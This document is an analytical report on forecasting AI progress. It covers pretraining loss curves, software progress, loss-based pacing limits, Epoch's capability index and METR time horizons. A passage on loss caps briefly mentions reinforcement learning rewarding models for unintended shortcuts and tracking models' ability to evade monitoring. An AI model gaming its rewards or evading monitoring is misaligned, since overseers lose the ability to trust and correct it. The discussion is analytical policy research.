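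The runs would need about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP in total, which would cost $28 million at Grok 4's rate of roughly a dollar per 10^18 FLOP. Each combination would have to be tuned properly, because badly tuned old methods would make progress look faster than it was, and this tuning could multiply the cost several times. Academic researchers can't afford this. Gundlach and colleagues, for example, ran their final experiments in three days on eight chips. But the cost would be a small fraction of what Anthropic spends on compute in one quarter.

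The researchers would have to score every model on the same unseen text and on test questions written after all the datasets were collected, so that newer data couldn't contain the answers. They would also need to repeat the comparison with each year's reinforcement learning methods, since pretraining accounts for only part of the gain.

If the curves for successive years were parallel, software progress would not depend on scale, and a slowdown in compute growth would have little effect on it. If the curves spread apart as compute grew, the researchers could report two rates of software progress. They could measure the rate without compute growth from the gain between years at a fixed budget, and the rate with compute growth from the gain at the budgets developers actually used. Most existing estimates are closer to the second rate.

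## Whether better prediction of data means greater ability

Most estimates of software progress compare models at the same loss and treat them as equally good. Forecasters who start from computing power need a similar assumption, because scaling laws predict a model's loss rather than what the model can do. Outsiders could once check this assumption only on small or openly available models, because the leading companies kept their losses secret. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published theirs, and their senior scientists disagreed about how much can be learned from the figures.

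### OpenAI's figures

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published the log-perplexity (another name for the loss) of 13 OpenAI base models, starting with GPT-3.5. A base model has finished pretraining but has not yet gone through reinforcement learning. OpenAI tested all 13 on the same code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of their training data.

The scores use natural logarithms, so perplexity is e raised to the power of the score. For GPT-3.5 and a later model that scored 0.76, it is:

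e^0.99 = 2.69 and e^0.76 = 2.14

The log-perplexities below are approximate values from Aubard's *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (2026). The last column gives the typical probability (the geometric mean) of the correct token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Probability of the correct token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Unnamed model with new results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
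| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

Prediction loss on this code fell by 0.23 nats per token between GPT-3.5, the first ChatGPT model, and a later model that does original mathematics. That improvement looks small or enormous depending on the unit. A perfect coding scheme would compress a 1,000-token file of this code to about 179 bytes using GPT-3.5's predictions and 137 bytes using the later model's, a saving of less than a quarter. But the later model also gives the file a probability about 10^100 times higher, because the advantage on each token compounds over the whole file. A forecaster can't infer from either figure how much more the later model can do.

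### Why better compression could produce ability

Pachocki considers progress in compression the key to understanding progress in AI, because he thinks later methods mostly harness what pretraining has already created.

Training a model to predict data could give it general ability. Suppose a program defines a function that counts the working days between two dates, then tests it by comparing the result for two particular dates with a number. A model that has learned only what code usually looks like can predict that a number comes next, but not which one. To give the right number a high probability, the model has to work out what the function returns. Pretraining rewards accurate prediction of every token on every subject, so the model tends to acquire whatever skills help it predict, without anyone having to list them in advance.

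A lower loss does not necessarily mean better reasoning, because loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose one token in a hundred takes real reasoning, and a better model raises the probability of those tokens from 1/20 to 1/2. The loss on each falls by 2.3, but the average loss falls by only 0.023. Another model could achieve the same average fall by getting very slightly better at guessing variable names and punctuation, without learning to reason.

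Raschka observes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) that log-perplexity tracks how well models seem to perform in practice. He also says that pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets it apply the knowledge to a task. On this account, a more capable product eventually requires a model that predicts data better, but a company can improve the product for some time without one.

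### The acceleration in 2026

METR's analysis of the series found that log-perplexity began falling much faster in February 2026. Cotra and Denain, with their colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines joined at a breakpoint, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the breakpoint and 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the fit, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's range is about four to ten.

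The older rate averages a quick improvement and a long pause. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2, almost three years later, scored close to GPT-4, and that the one clear improvement in between was GPT-4.5, a larger model. OpenAI's products became far more capable over those years, but almost entirely because of training done after pretraining and the switch to models that reason before answering. Its pretraining started improving again with GPT-5.3.

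Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute instead of the date on the horizontal axis. If the recent models lie on the old curve of loss against compute, OpenAI has mostly trained larger models. If they lie below it, the company has found better methods or data.

### Possible causes

The most consequential explanation is that AI has begun to speed up the research behind pretraining. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz says that much of the acceleration in AI research seems to consist of gains in compute efficiency, which would lower the loss even with the same chips. METR based its estimate of AI's contribution on a study of Anthropic, not OpenAI. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. METR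 adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Even if METR is right about Anthropic, AI assistance alone is too weak to explain OpenAI's curve. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, estimates that AI labour has given about a twofold speed-up so far. Doubling a rate of 0.022 gives 0.044, well below the measured rate of 0.156. The timing also counts against this explanation, because models released in early 2026 rest on research from 2024 and 2025, when AI systems were much less useful to researchers.

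A more ordinary explanation, given by gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied two years of accumulated improvements by human researchers, and used chips that had piled up in the meantime. According to gw, it was widely known that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so there was time for another scale-up. gw calls this explanation "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out.

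A backlog of unused improvements would look like acceleration when released. Suppose research makes it possible to lower the loss by 0.05 every year, but a company can't use any of the improvements for two years. Its published loss stays flat, then drops by 0.10 within a few months. Anyone who fits two lines to the data will find a large change in the rate of progress, although the research proceeded at a steady pace.

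A rough calculation supports the backlog explanation. If effective compute grew 15× a year for three and a half years from GPT-4, whose loss was 0.91, the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 would reduce the loss to 62% of its starting value, or about 0.57. If 0.50 of the loss comes from text that nobody could predict, only the other 0.41 shrinks, and the result is 0.755. OpenAI's actual loss in late 2026 is 0.76, which is no better than either estimate. Ordinary growth in compute and software would therefore have produced about the same loss or a lower one, unless the unpredictable part is larger than about 0.51. The exponent comes from different data and older methods, so this is only a plausibility check, but it shows that a steep recent slope doesn't require unusually fast progress over the whole period.

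METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. It thinks one reason for the difference may be that Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was almost flat. A backlog specific to OpenAI would produce roughly this pattern, but it wouldn't explain the smaller acceleration at Anthropic, which had no known two-year pause. AI assistance could account for some of that acceleration.

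The remaining possibility is that the shape of the curve comes from the measurement. Mowshowitz, who reports that Toby Ord has this concern, doubts it himself, though the small test set makes it possible. He also describes a worry that OpenAI, which changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, may not have corrected for the change. For example, if the old method splits a file into 1,000 tokens and GPT-4's total surprisal is 910 nats, the loss is 0.91 per token. If the new method needs only 950 tokens and a better model brings the total down to 860 nats, the loss is 0.905 per token. Total surprisal has fallen by more than 5%, but the chart shows almost no change. An uncorrected switch could therefore make the pause look flatter than it was, but it would not produce the fall in 2026.

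Another criticism is that the test consists of code. Companies have recently trained their models on much more code, so better prediction of code might overstate the improvement on everything else. Ivanov checked this on open-weight models by measuring their loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all newer than the models' training data. The three measures were strongly correlated, and his results hardly changed whichever one he used. This makes the criticism less likely to matter, although he had no access to OpenAI's models.

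A backlog is the best single explanation of OpenAI's change of pace, since it fits both the long pause and the difference from Anthropic. AI research assistants may also have contributed, and a backlog gives no reason to expect the faster rate to last.

### Models with the same loss and different ability

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4, 2026, by publishing the company's own loss curve. Each company measures loss on its own code, so readers can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool. He mainly objects that large-scale reinforcement learning has greatly increased ability while barely changing loss.

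His evidence includes models from both companies, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists with their scores on AECI, a capability index that Anthropic uses.

| Model | Loss | AECI score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
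| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o in ability, although their losses differ by only 0.002. Since o3 is a reasoning model, its advantage must come almost entirely from what happened after pretraining. GPT-4.5 predicts data much better than o3 but scores 12 points lower in ability. Ranking these four OpenAI models by loss would put GPT-4.5 first, but it ranks third in ability.

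The table also shows that loss matters. GPT-4.5 has no long reasoning stage and still beats GPT-4o by 10 points. If a 0.028 fall in loss adds 10 points, matching o3's 22-point advantage over GPT-4o through lower loss alone would take a fall of about 0.06, or almost three years of progress at OpenAI's older rate. Two models are too few to estimate this relationship well, but the comparison gives some idea of how much a forecaster who tracked only loss would have missed in 2024 and 2025.

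Kaplan's pairs are weaker evidence against Pachocki's claim about where intelligence comes from. Pachocki accepts that his measure leaves out the gains from reasoning while a model is in use. He could argue that GPT-4o already contained most of what o3 needed and that reinforcement learning taught the model to use it. Testing this would require applying the same reinforcement learning to base models with different losses. If the models with lower loss gained much more from it, loss would be a good guide to how much later training can achieve, though not to whether a company has done that training.

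Epoch AI finds that progress on several measures of ability accelerated when companies introduced reasoning models, while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. When the loss began to fall quickly in 2026, neither the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) nor METR's own index showed a matching change in trend. In a research note of December 5, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens. A model that gets more out of a long chain of reasoning can score higher on tests without predicting text any better. If OpenAI's recent progress has come more from pretraining and its earlier progress more from reasoning, ability could rise steadily while loss falls in steps. Techkoll notes that METR presents this explanation as a hypothesis and reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

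Epoch AI found that progress on WeirdML V2 didn't accelerate when reasoning models arrived. The test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning has not focused on conditions this restrictive.

This history complicates the evidence for AI-assisted research. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page begun in 2024), observes that OpenAI and Anthropic have each had one roughly twofold acceleration in ability, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. Nobody attributed the 2024 acceleration to AI research assistants, which were not good enough yet. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may have had the same cause as OpenAI's, large-scale reinforcement learning, which arrived later at Anthropic. This is a serious alternative to METR's account of ability, but it can't explain why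 the loss of either company's models fell faster in 2026, because reinforcement learning hardly changes the loss.

### How much progress happens at a fixed loss

Kaplan's examples show that ability can rise without a fall in loss, but he chose them to make that point. Ivanov measured how much this matters across a wider group. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters, and fitted a simple formula:

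ECI score = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

The log-perplexity is that of the base model, adjusted so that different ways of splitting text into tokens don't affect it. The score is that of the finished model. The constant c is therefore the yearly gain in ability among models that predict text equally well. Ivanov's estimate is 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so:

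6.9 / 13.3 = 52%

The interval for this share runs from 35% to 75%. Roughly half of the progress would have happened without any improvement in pretraining loss, and the other half was associated with better prediction. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, which is a good fit for two variables.

Loss clearly matters, since otherwise the share it doesn't explain would be close to 100%. But a forecaster who used loss alone would miss about half of the gain in ability over a year and a half. Nineteen models is a small sample, and Ivanov had to leave out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it didn't fit on his machine. Looking only at models from one developer changed the estimate more than the other checks did, though the headline figure stayed within every check's margin of error. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. Open-weight developers can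 train on the outputs of stronger models, which may raise their models' scores at a given loss, but the leading developer has no stronger model to train on.

### Limits based on loss

Pachocki proposes that companies also use loss, together with other measurements, to set common limits. They would promise not to cross each limit until they had made specified progress in understanding and monitoring their models' behaviour. Aubard notes that the proposal came with no signed agreement and no threshold that the industry had adopted.

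Under such a limit, a company would use a scaling law to predict the loss of the large model it planned to build. If the predicted loss fell below the limit, the company would shrink or postpone the training run. It would also measure the finished base model's loss before starting reinforcement learning, so it could find a breach while the model was still relatively hard to use for anything dangerous. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for such limits.

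A limit on loss has a large advantage over a limit on training compute because it would stop improvement in loss whether it came from chips, methods or data. With a fixed compute budget, a company can still build better models as software improves. If software progress cuts the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, the company's loss would fall by about 5% a year under Kaplan and colleagues' law.

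Kaplan's main objection is stronger here, because a model at the limit could keep improving through reinforcement learning. Ivanov calculates that, if his result held for the leading companies, capping loss would at most halve the speed of progress. He adds that halving it could still be worthwhile and might even be the right amount. But his 52% comes from years when developers were free to improve both stages of training. Under a cap they would move money and researchers to the later stages, which could then advance faster. However, if Ord's estimates are right and the gains from reinforcement learning soon become extremely expensive, a cap on loss would slow progress by more than Ivanov's calculation implies.

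Kaplan also thinks the shift towards reinforcement learning could be dangerous in itself. Reinforcement learning can reward a model for getting results in ways its developers didn't intend and may not notice. A policy meant to give people time to understand their models could therefore lead companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, the stage of training that most needs watching.

His other objection is that companies could manipulate the number. Developers normally want the lowest possible loss, but under a cap a developer would benefit from making its model appear to predict badly, which it could do by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text however capable it was.

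A less obvious trick is to make a simple change to the model's probabilities. Suppose the minimum allowed loss is 0.70 and a company's model scores 0.68. The company multiplies every probability by 0.95 and spreads the remaining 5% over tokens that never appear in the test. The loss rises by −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, to 0.73, and the model appears to comply. It still ranks the plausible next tokens in the same order, so its abilities are almost unchanged. An auditor with access to the model could catch this by rescaling the probabilities. It would be harder to catch a company that held back its best code until after the official measurement and then trained on it under another name.

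Kaplan instead proposes tracking several things together, including overall ability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, and he offers to share data with OpenAI and other companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes related measures of how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. These measures are closer to the dangers people worry about, but most depend on a company's own classifications, which outsiders would find harder to reproduce than a model's loss.

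Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would instead limit the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. Their definition of this work deliberately errs towards counting too much, so that a company can't escape the limit by relabelling what it does. The limit could cover reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, which would address Kaplan's worry. But better software would still let a company do more with the same compute, which a cap on loss would prevent. Using both limits would be harder to evade than using either alone, because a company that got more out of its permitted compute would lower its loss and run into the cap.

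### What loss can forecast

Loss works best for forecasting how well the next base model will predict text, and developers already use it this way. Outsiders can make similar forecasts over short periods, though the long pause at OpenAI shows that a company may fail to build the model that the trend implies.

Loss is a much poorer guide to which abilities a model will have. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Pachocki connects 0.76 with new mathematics only after the fact, and he doesn't know what will appear at 0.68–0.70.

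Many tasks require a long series of correct steps, so a small improvement in each step can turn a task that a model almost never finishes into one that it finishes regularly. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time completes a hundred steps without a mistake in only 5% of attempts. At 99%, it succeeds in 37%. The loss doesn't predict this change because it is an average over all the text and doesn't show how reliable the model is at the steps a particular task needs. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to notice and correct its mistakes, which can raise its success rate without changing the loss.

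When OpenAI's loss will reach 0.70 depends on what caused the recent acceleration. If OpenAI has mainly been working through a backlog, neither of METR's two rates is a good guide, and it makes more sense to average over both the pause and the recovery. The loss fell from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 in about three and a half years, or 0.043 a year. At that rate, it would reach 0.70 in about 17 months, in the spring of 2028. If a base model reached 0.70 by the middle of 2027, that would be evidence that more than a backlog was behind the improvement, provided that OpenAI kept publishing its scores on the same test.

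## How steadily measured ability has risen

Forecasters can tell little from a model's loss about which tasks it can do, so they also follow test scores. Any one test is informative only for a while, because early models get almost everything wrong, later ones improve quickly, and soon the best get almost everything right. To follow progress for longer, Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, and METR measures tasks by how long people need to do them.

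### How Epoch AI joins tests into one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a simple form of item response theory, which exam designers developed to compare people who had answered different questions. It gives each person an ability and each question a difficulty, and the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between them. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues put AI models in place of people and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in place of single questions:

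score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model scores 73% when its ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% when it is two units above, and 27% when it is one unit below.

The formula can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as a third model shares a test with each of them. In this invented example, α is 1 for both tests and test A has a difficulty of 0.

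| Model | Score on test A | Score on test B | Ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 50% | Not tested | 0 |
| Y | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Z | Not tested | 73% | 4 |

Model Y scores 88% on test A, so its ability is 2, two units above the test's difficulty. It scores 27% on test B, so B's difficulty is 3, one unit above Y's ability. Model Z scores 73% on B, so its ability is 4. The formula then predicts that Z would score 98% on test A and that X would score only 5% on test B.

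Ho and colleagues estimated all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, from 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, so they left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

The formula depends only on the gap between C and D, so adding the same number to every ability and difficulty changes nothing. Epoch AI now chooses the zero and the size of a unit by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. On this scale, GPT-4 is about 25 points below GPT-5.

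### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which measures a model's ability in a more familiar unit, hours. A model's time horizon is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve of this form:

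chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here t is the time a person needs and h is the model's horizon. The formula is the same as Epoch AI's, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. If h is two hours and β is 0.6, the model succeeds on 80% of 24-minute tasks, 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons can be wider in practice. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50% success and one hour at 80%.

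A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. An agent with that horizon succeeds at about half of two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success on a particular task can be far from 50%. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

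The people METR times are also new to each task. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) reports that METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as these outsiders at tasks drawn from METR's code. A task that takes an outsider 27 hours might therefore take someone who knows the project less than three hours.

### The current trends

The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, according to Epoch AI. Models without long reasoning have improved by only 6 points a year. Fourteen points is a little over half the gap between GPT-4's score and GPT-5's.

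METR's time horizons have grown exponentially, but the measured rate depends on the period and the tasks. The first five rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which compared an old set of 170 tasks with a revised set of 228. The last row comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

| Period | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
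| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019–2025 | Old set | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | Old set | 165 days | 4.6× |
| Since 2023 | Revised set | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | Old set | 109 days | 10× |
| Since 2024 | Revised set | 89 days | 17× |
| Latest estimate, November 2026 | New, harder tasks added | 3.6 months (110 days) | 10× |

Changing the tasks made progress since 2023 look faster because it lowered the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The latest annual growth rate is about three times the original one, but no higher than METR's January estimates for the period since 2024. Time horizons therefore show no clear sign of a second acceleration in 2026.

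The ECI and the time horizon largely agree. Ho and colleagues found that a model's ability score explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of its horizon. On their fit, each additional ECI point corresponds to a horizon about 17% longer. A rise of 14 points a year therefore implies that the horizon doubles every 3.8 months, close to METR's figure of 3.6, while a rise of 6 points a year implies a doubling about every nine months.

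Estimates for individual models are much less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in March 2026 METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the latest growth rate, models would take 13 months to go from the bottom of that interval to the top. The revised set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable and then added harder tasks. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on these.

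The level also depends on which problems researchers choose. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applied a similar method to another set of coding problems and got 38 hours for Opus 4.6, three times METR's figure, and 24 minutes for GPT-4, almost seven times METR's. But its doubling time, 4.8 months, is much closer to METR's. A forecaster can therefore trust the growth rate more than any claim about the length of task AI can do now.

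### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether progress had accelerated. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2.

It fitted eight curves to each. The first was a single straight line, and the second was a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The third was a line that could bend once, at whatever date fitted best. The other five steepen continuously: a line with a slight logarithmic bend, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

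A more flexible curve will usually fit past data better, even when it predicts badly. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve only to earlier models (for the ECI, those from before June 2024) and measured its errors on later ones. It then repeated the test, adding one model to the fit each time, until the data ran out, a method called expanding-window cross-validation. Epoch AI compared the curves mainly by their typical error over the following six months, and checked whether leaving out a few observations would change which one did best.

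The pair of lines did best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. On any one measure, though, several of the steepening curves did about as well. The results are strong evidence that progress since 2023 hasn't followed one straight line, but they don't show whether it has settled at a faster rate or is still accelerating.

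That difference matters within two years. At a steady 14 points a year, the ECI would gain 28 points in that time, which on Ho and colleagues' fit would make the time horizon 77 times longer. If the rate instead rose evenly from 14 to 22 points a year over the same period, the ECI would gain 36 points and the horizon would become 265 times longer.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, possibly because it limits attempts and tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. Separate time-horizon estimates for WeirdML don't show acceleration either. Between GPT-4 in June 2023 and OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, the horizon doubled every 3.8 months. From then until Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it doubled every 6.5 months. The interval for GPT-4's horizon runs from 4 to 51 minutes, so the apparent slowdown may be noise.

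### One acceleration at each company

A trend in the best score can hide what individual companies are doing. As nostalgebraist observed, OpenAI accelerated once, in 2024, and Anthropic once, in late 2025. Between those dates, OpenAI led for long enough that its trend nearly matched the overall one. Anthropic's pace had been slightly higher than OpenAI's before either company accelerated, so it was also slightly higher after both had, and Anthropic caught up.

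A hypothetical example illustrates the effect on the joint trend. Two companies both start at 130 points. The first has just sped up from 7 to 14 points a year. The second continues at 8 points a year for another year, then speeds up to 16.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First company | 130 | 144 | 158 | 172 | 186 | 200 |
| Second company | 130 | 138 | 154 | 170 | 186 | 202 |
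| Best score | 130 | 144 | 158 | 172 | 186 | 202 |

Both companies doubled their rate of improvement, but the best score went from rising 7 points a year to 14 and then only to 16. After both doublings, the frontier was moving a little over twice as fast as before, not four times as fast. Expecting another doubling soon because there had been two in about a year would be a mistake.

For the frontier to accelerate much further, a company would have to speed up a second time. Whether OpenAI does so would help test the explanations for Anthropic's acceleration. If AI research assistants caused it, OpenAI should speed up again once its own assistants are equally useful. If Anthropic sped up because it was late in scaling up reinforcement learning, OpenAI has already had that gain, so this explanation gives no reason to expect a second speed-up. nostalgebraist's reading depends on sparse and noisy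 scores, but it is a good reason not to assume that the whole industry will speed up as Anthropic recently did.

Even Anthropic's change may be partly a one-time jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's internal index and found that a one-time jump followed by a smaller acceleration also fits well. The jump came with Mythos, a new and larger family of models, and the later slope is 1.63 times the earlier one. METR's faster trend is 29 points a year on this index. If that is 1.9 times the old rate, dprkay's version implies about 25 points a year. Progress is still faster than before, but a forecaster shouldn't expect the jump to recur every year.

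### What an index without a natural unit can show

The ECI's trend is a straight line partly because of the formula behind it. The logistic curve treats a rise from 50% to 73% on a test as the same gain in ability as a rise from 73% to 88%. Ho and colleagues chose it for simplicity, and a different S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well while spacing the models differently. The data show which model is ahead much more reliably than how far ahead it is. Lewis found that replacing each ECI score with the model's rank makes little difference, since the two have a correlation of about 0.97.

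Although hours are a real unit, a model's time horizon isn't necessarily proportional to its ability. Lewis calculates that on METR's tasks, the time horizon roughly doubles with each additional 6% of tasks solved. The same progress therefore looks linear when plotted as the percentage of tasks solved and exponential when plotted as the time horizon. If ability were proportional to the time horizon, the gain from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes), released less than three months later, would exceed all previous progress in AI combined.

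These graphs therefore can't show that AI is becoming "twice as capable" every few months. But they can still be used to forecast the length of tasks that AI will be able to complete. If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, then about nine and a half months after a model with a 27-hour horizon, new models will complete half of similar month-long tasks (167 working hours). A forecaster who cares about those tasks can use this estimate without knowing how much more intelligent the new models are.

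The objection weakens claims of acceleration more, because stretching part of an axis can bend a straight line. Lewis suggests that this happened in 2024, when many harder tests appeared that separate models more sharply than the older ones did. Long tasks have the same effect. A small gain in reliability at each step greatly raises the chance of completing many steps in a row, so steady improvement would appear to speed up once models reached longer tasks.

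The slope α in item response theory is meant to correct for this, but it works only if every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape. If the correction fails, the ECI and the time horizon could share the same distortion, and their agreement about 2024 would be weaker evidence. Lewis considers the evidence for this far from conclusive. New tests and reasoning models arrived at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

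Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a related problem using 228 tasks and 26 models. Under METR's formula, every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. But difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of about 6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, about an hour. The leading models therefore passed through this easier range at about the time progress seemed to accelerate.

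That could exaggerate the jump in 2024, but it can't explain the pace since, because the rise from one hour to 27 hours was entirely above the easy stretch. That rise is 4.75 doublings in about 21 months, or one every 4.4 months, which is still much faster than the original trend.

### Coding, mathematics and work that is hard to check

The three measures that accelerated in Epoch AI's test focus on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and companies have deliberately tried to improve their models. Epoch AI cautions that progress on other kinds of tasks may not have sped up as much.

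The mix of tests can also change a company's apparent progress. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall ability predicted, and worse on one that uses images. An index with more coding would therefore favour Anthropic. Todd noticed that Claude Mythos Preview showed about six months' progress in two months on Anthropic's version of the ECI but seemed to be on trend on Epoch AI's. He guessed that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent tasks. A commenter replied that both charts used Anthropic's scores, one of them converted to Epoch AI's scale, so the contrast may be weak evidence about the tests.

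METR's November update added tasks that require more judgement. Models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had earlier found exponential trends in several other fields, but at different levels, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

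If ability were lower but grew at the same rate, the only effect on a forecast would be a delay. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from the ECI with data on real work inside AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap is 18 months of progress.

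Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied. A growing gap would be a more serious problem, because no fixed delay could correct the forecast. If the horizon on real work doubled every seven months while the benchmark horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would become about 310-fold in two years.

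OpenAI's own figures are more encouraging at a lower success rate. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. If success falls with task length as in the earlier example, where β was 0.6, the agents' time horizon doubled about 1.7 times in seven months, or once every four months. That growth rate is close to METR's, although the horizon is only about three hours, compared with METR's 27. Staff choose which tasks to give the agents, so if they assign harder work as the models improve, these figures will understate the rate of improvement.

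## How earlier forecasts turned out

People have used the growth of computing power to predict AI since at least the 1980s, so some of the dates they predicted have passed. Most of these forecasts combine a prediction about hardware with one about what AI will be able to do with it, and one has often been much more accurate than the other.

### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, needed a figure for the brain's computing power before he could say when computers would match it. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), he starts with the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs do a similar job. About a million nerve fibres carry signals from the retina, each for one small patch of the image, about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect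 an edge or a movement in one patch, so matching the retina takes:

1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10^9 instructions per second

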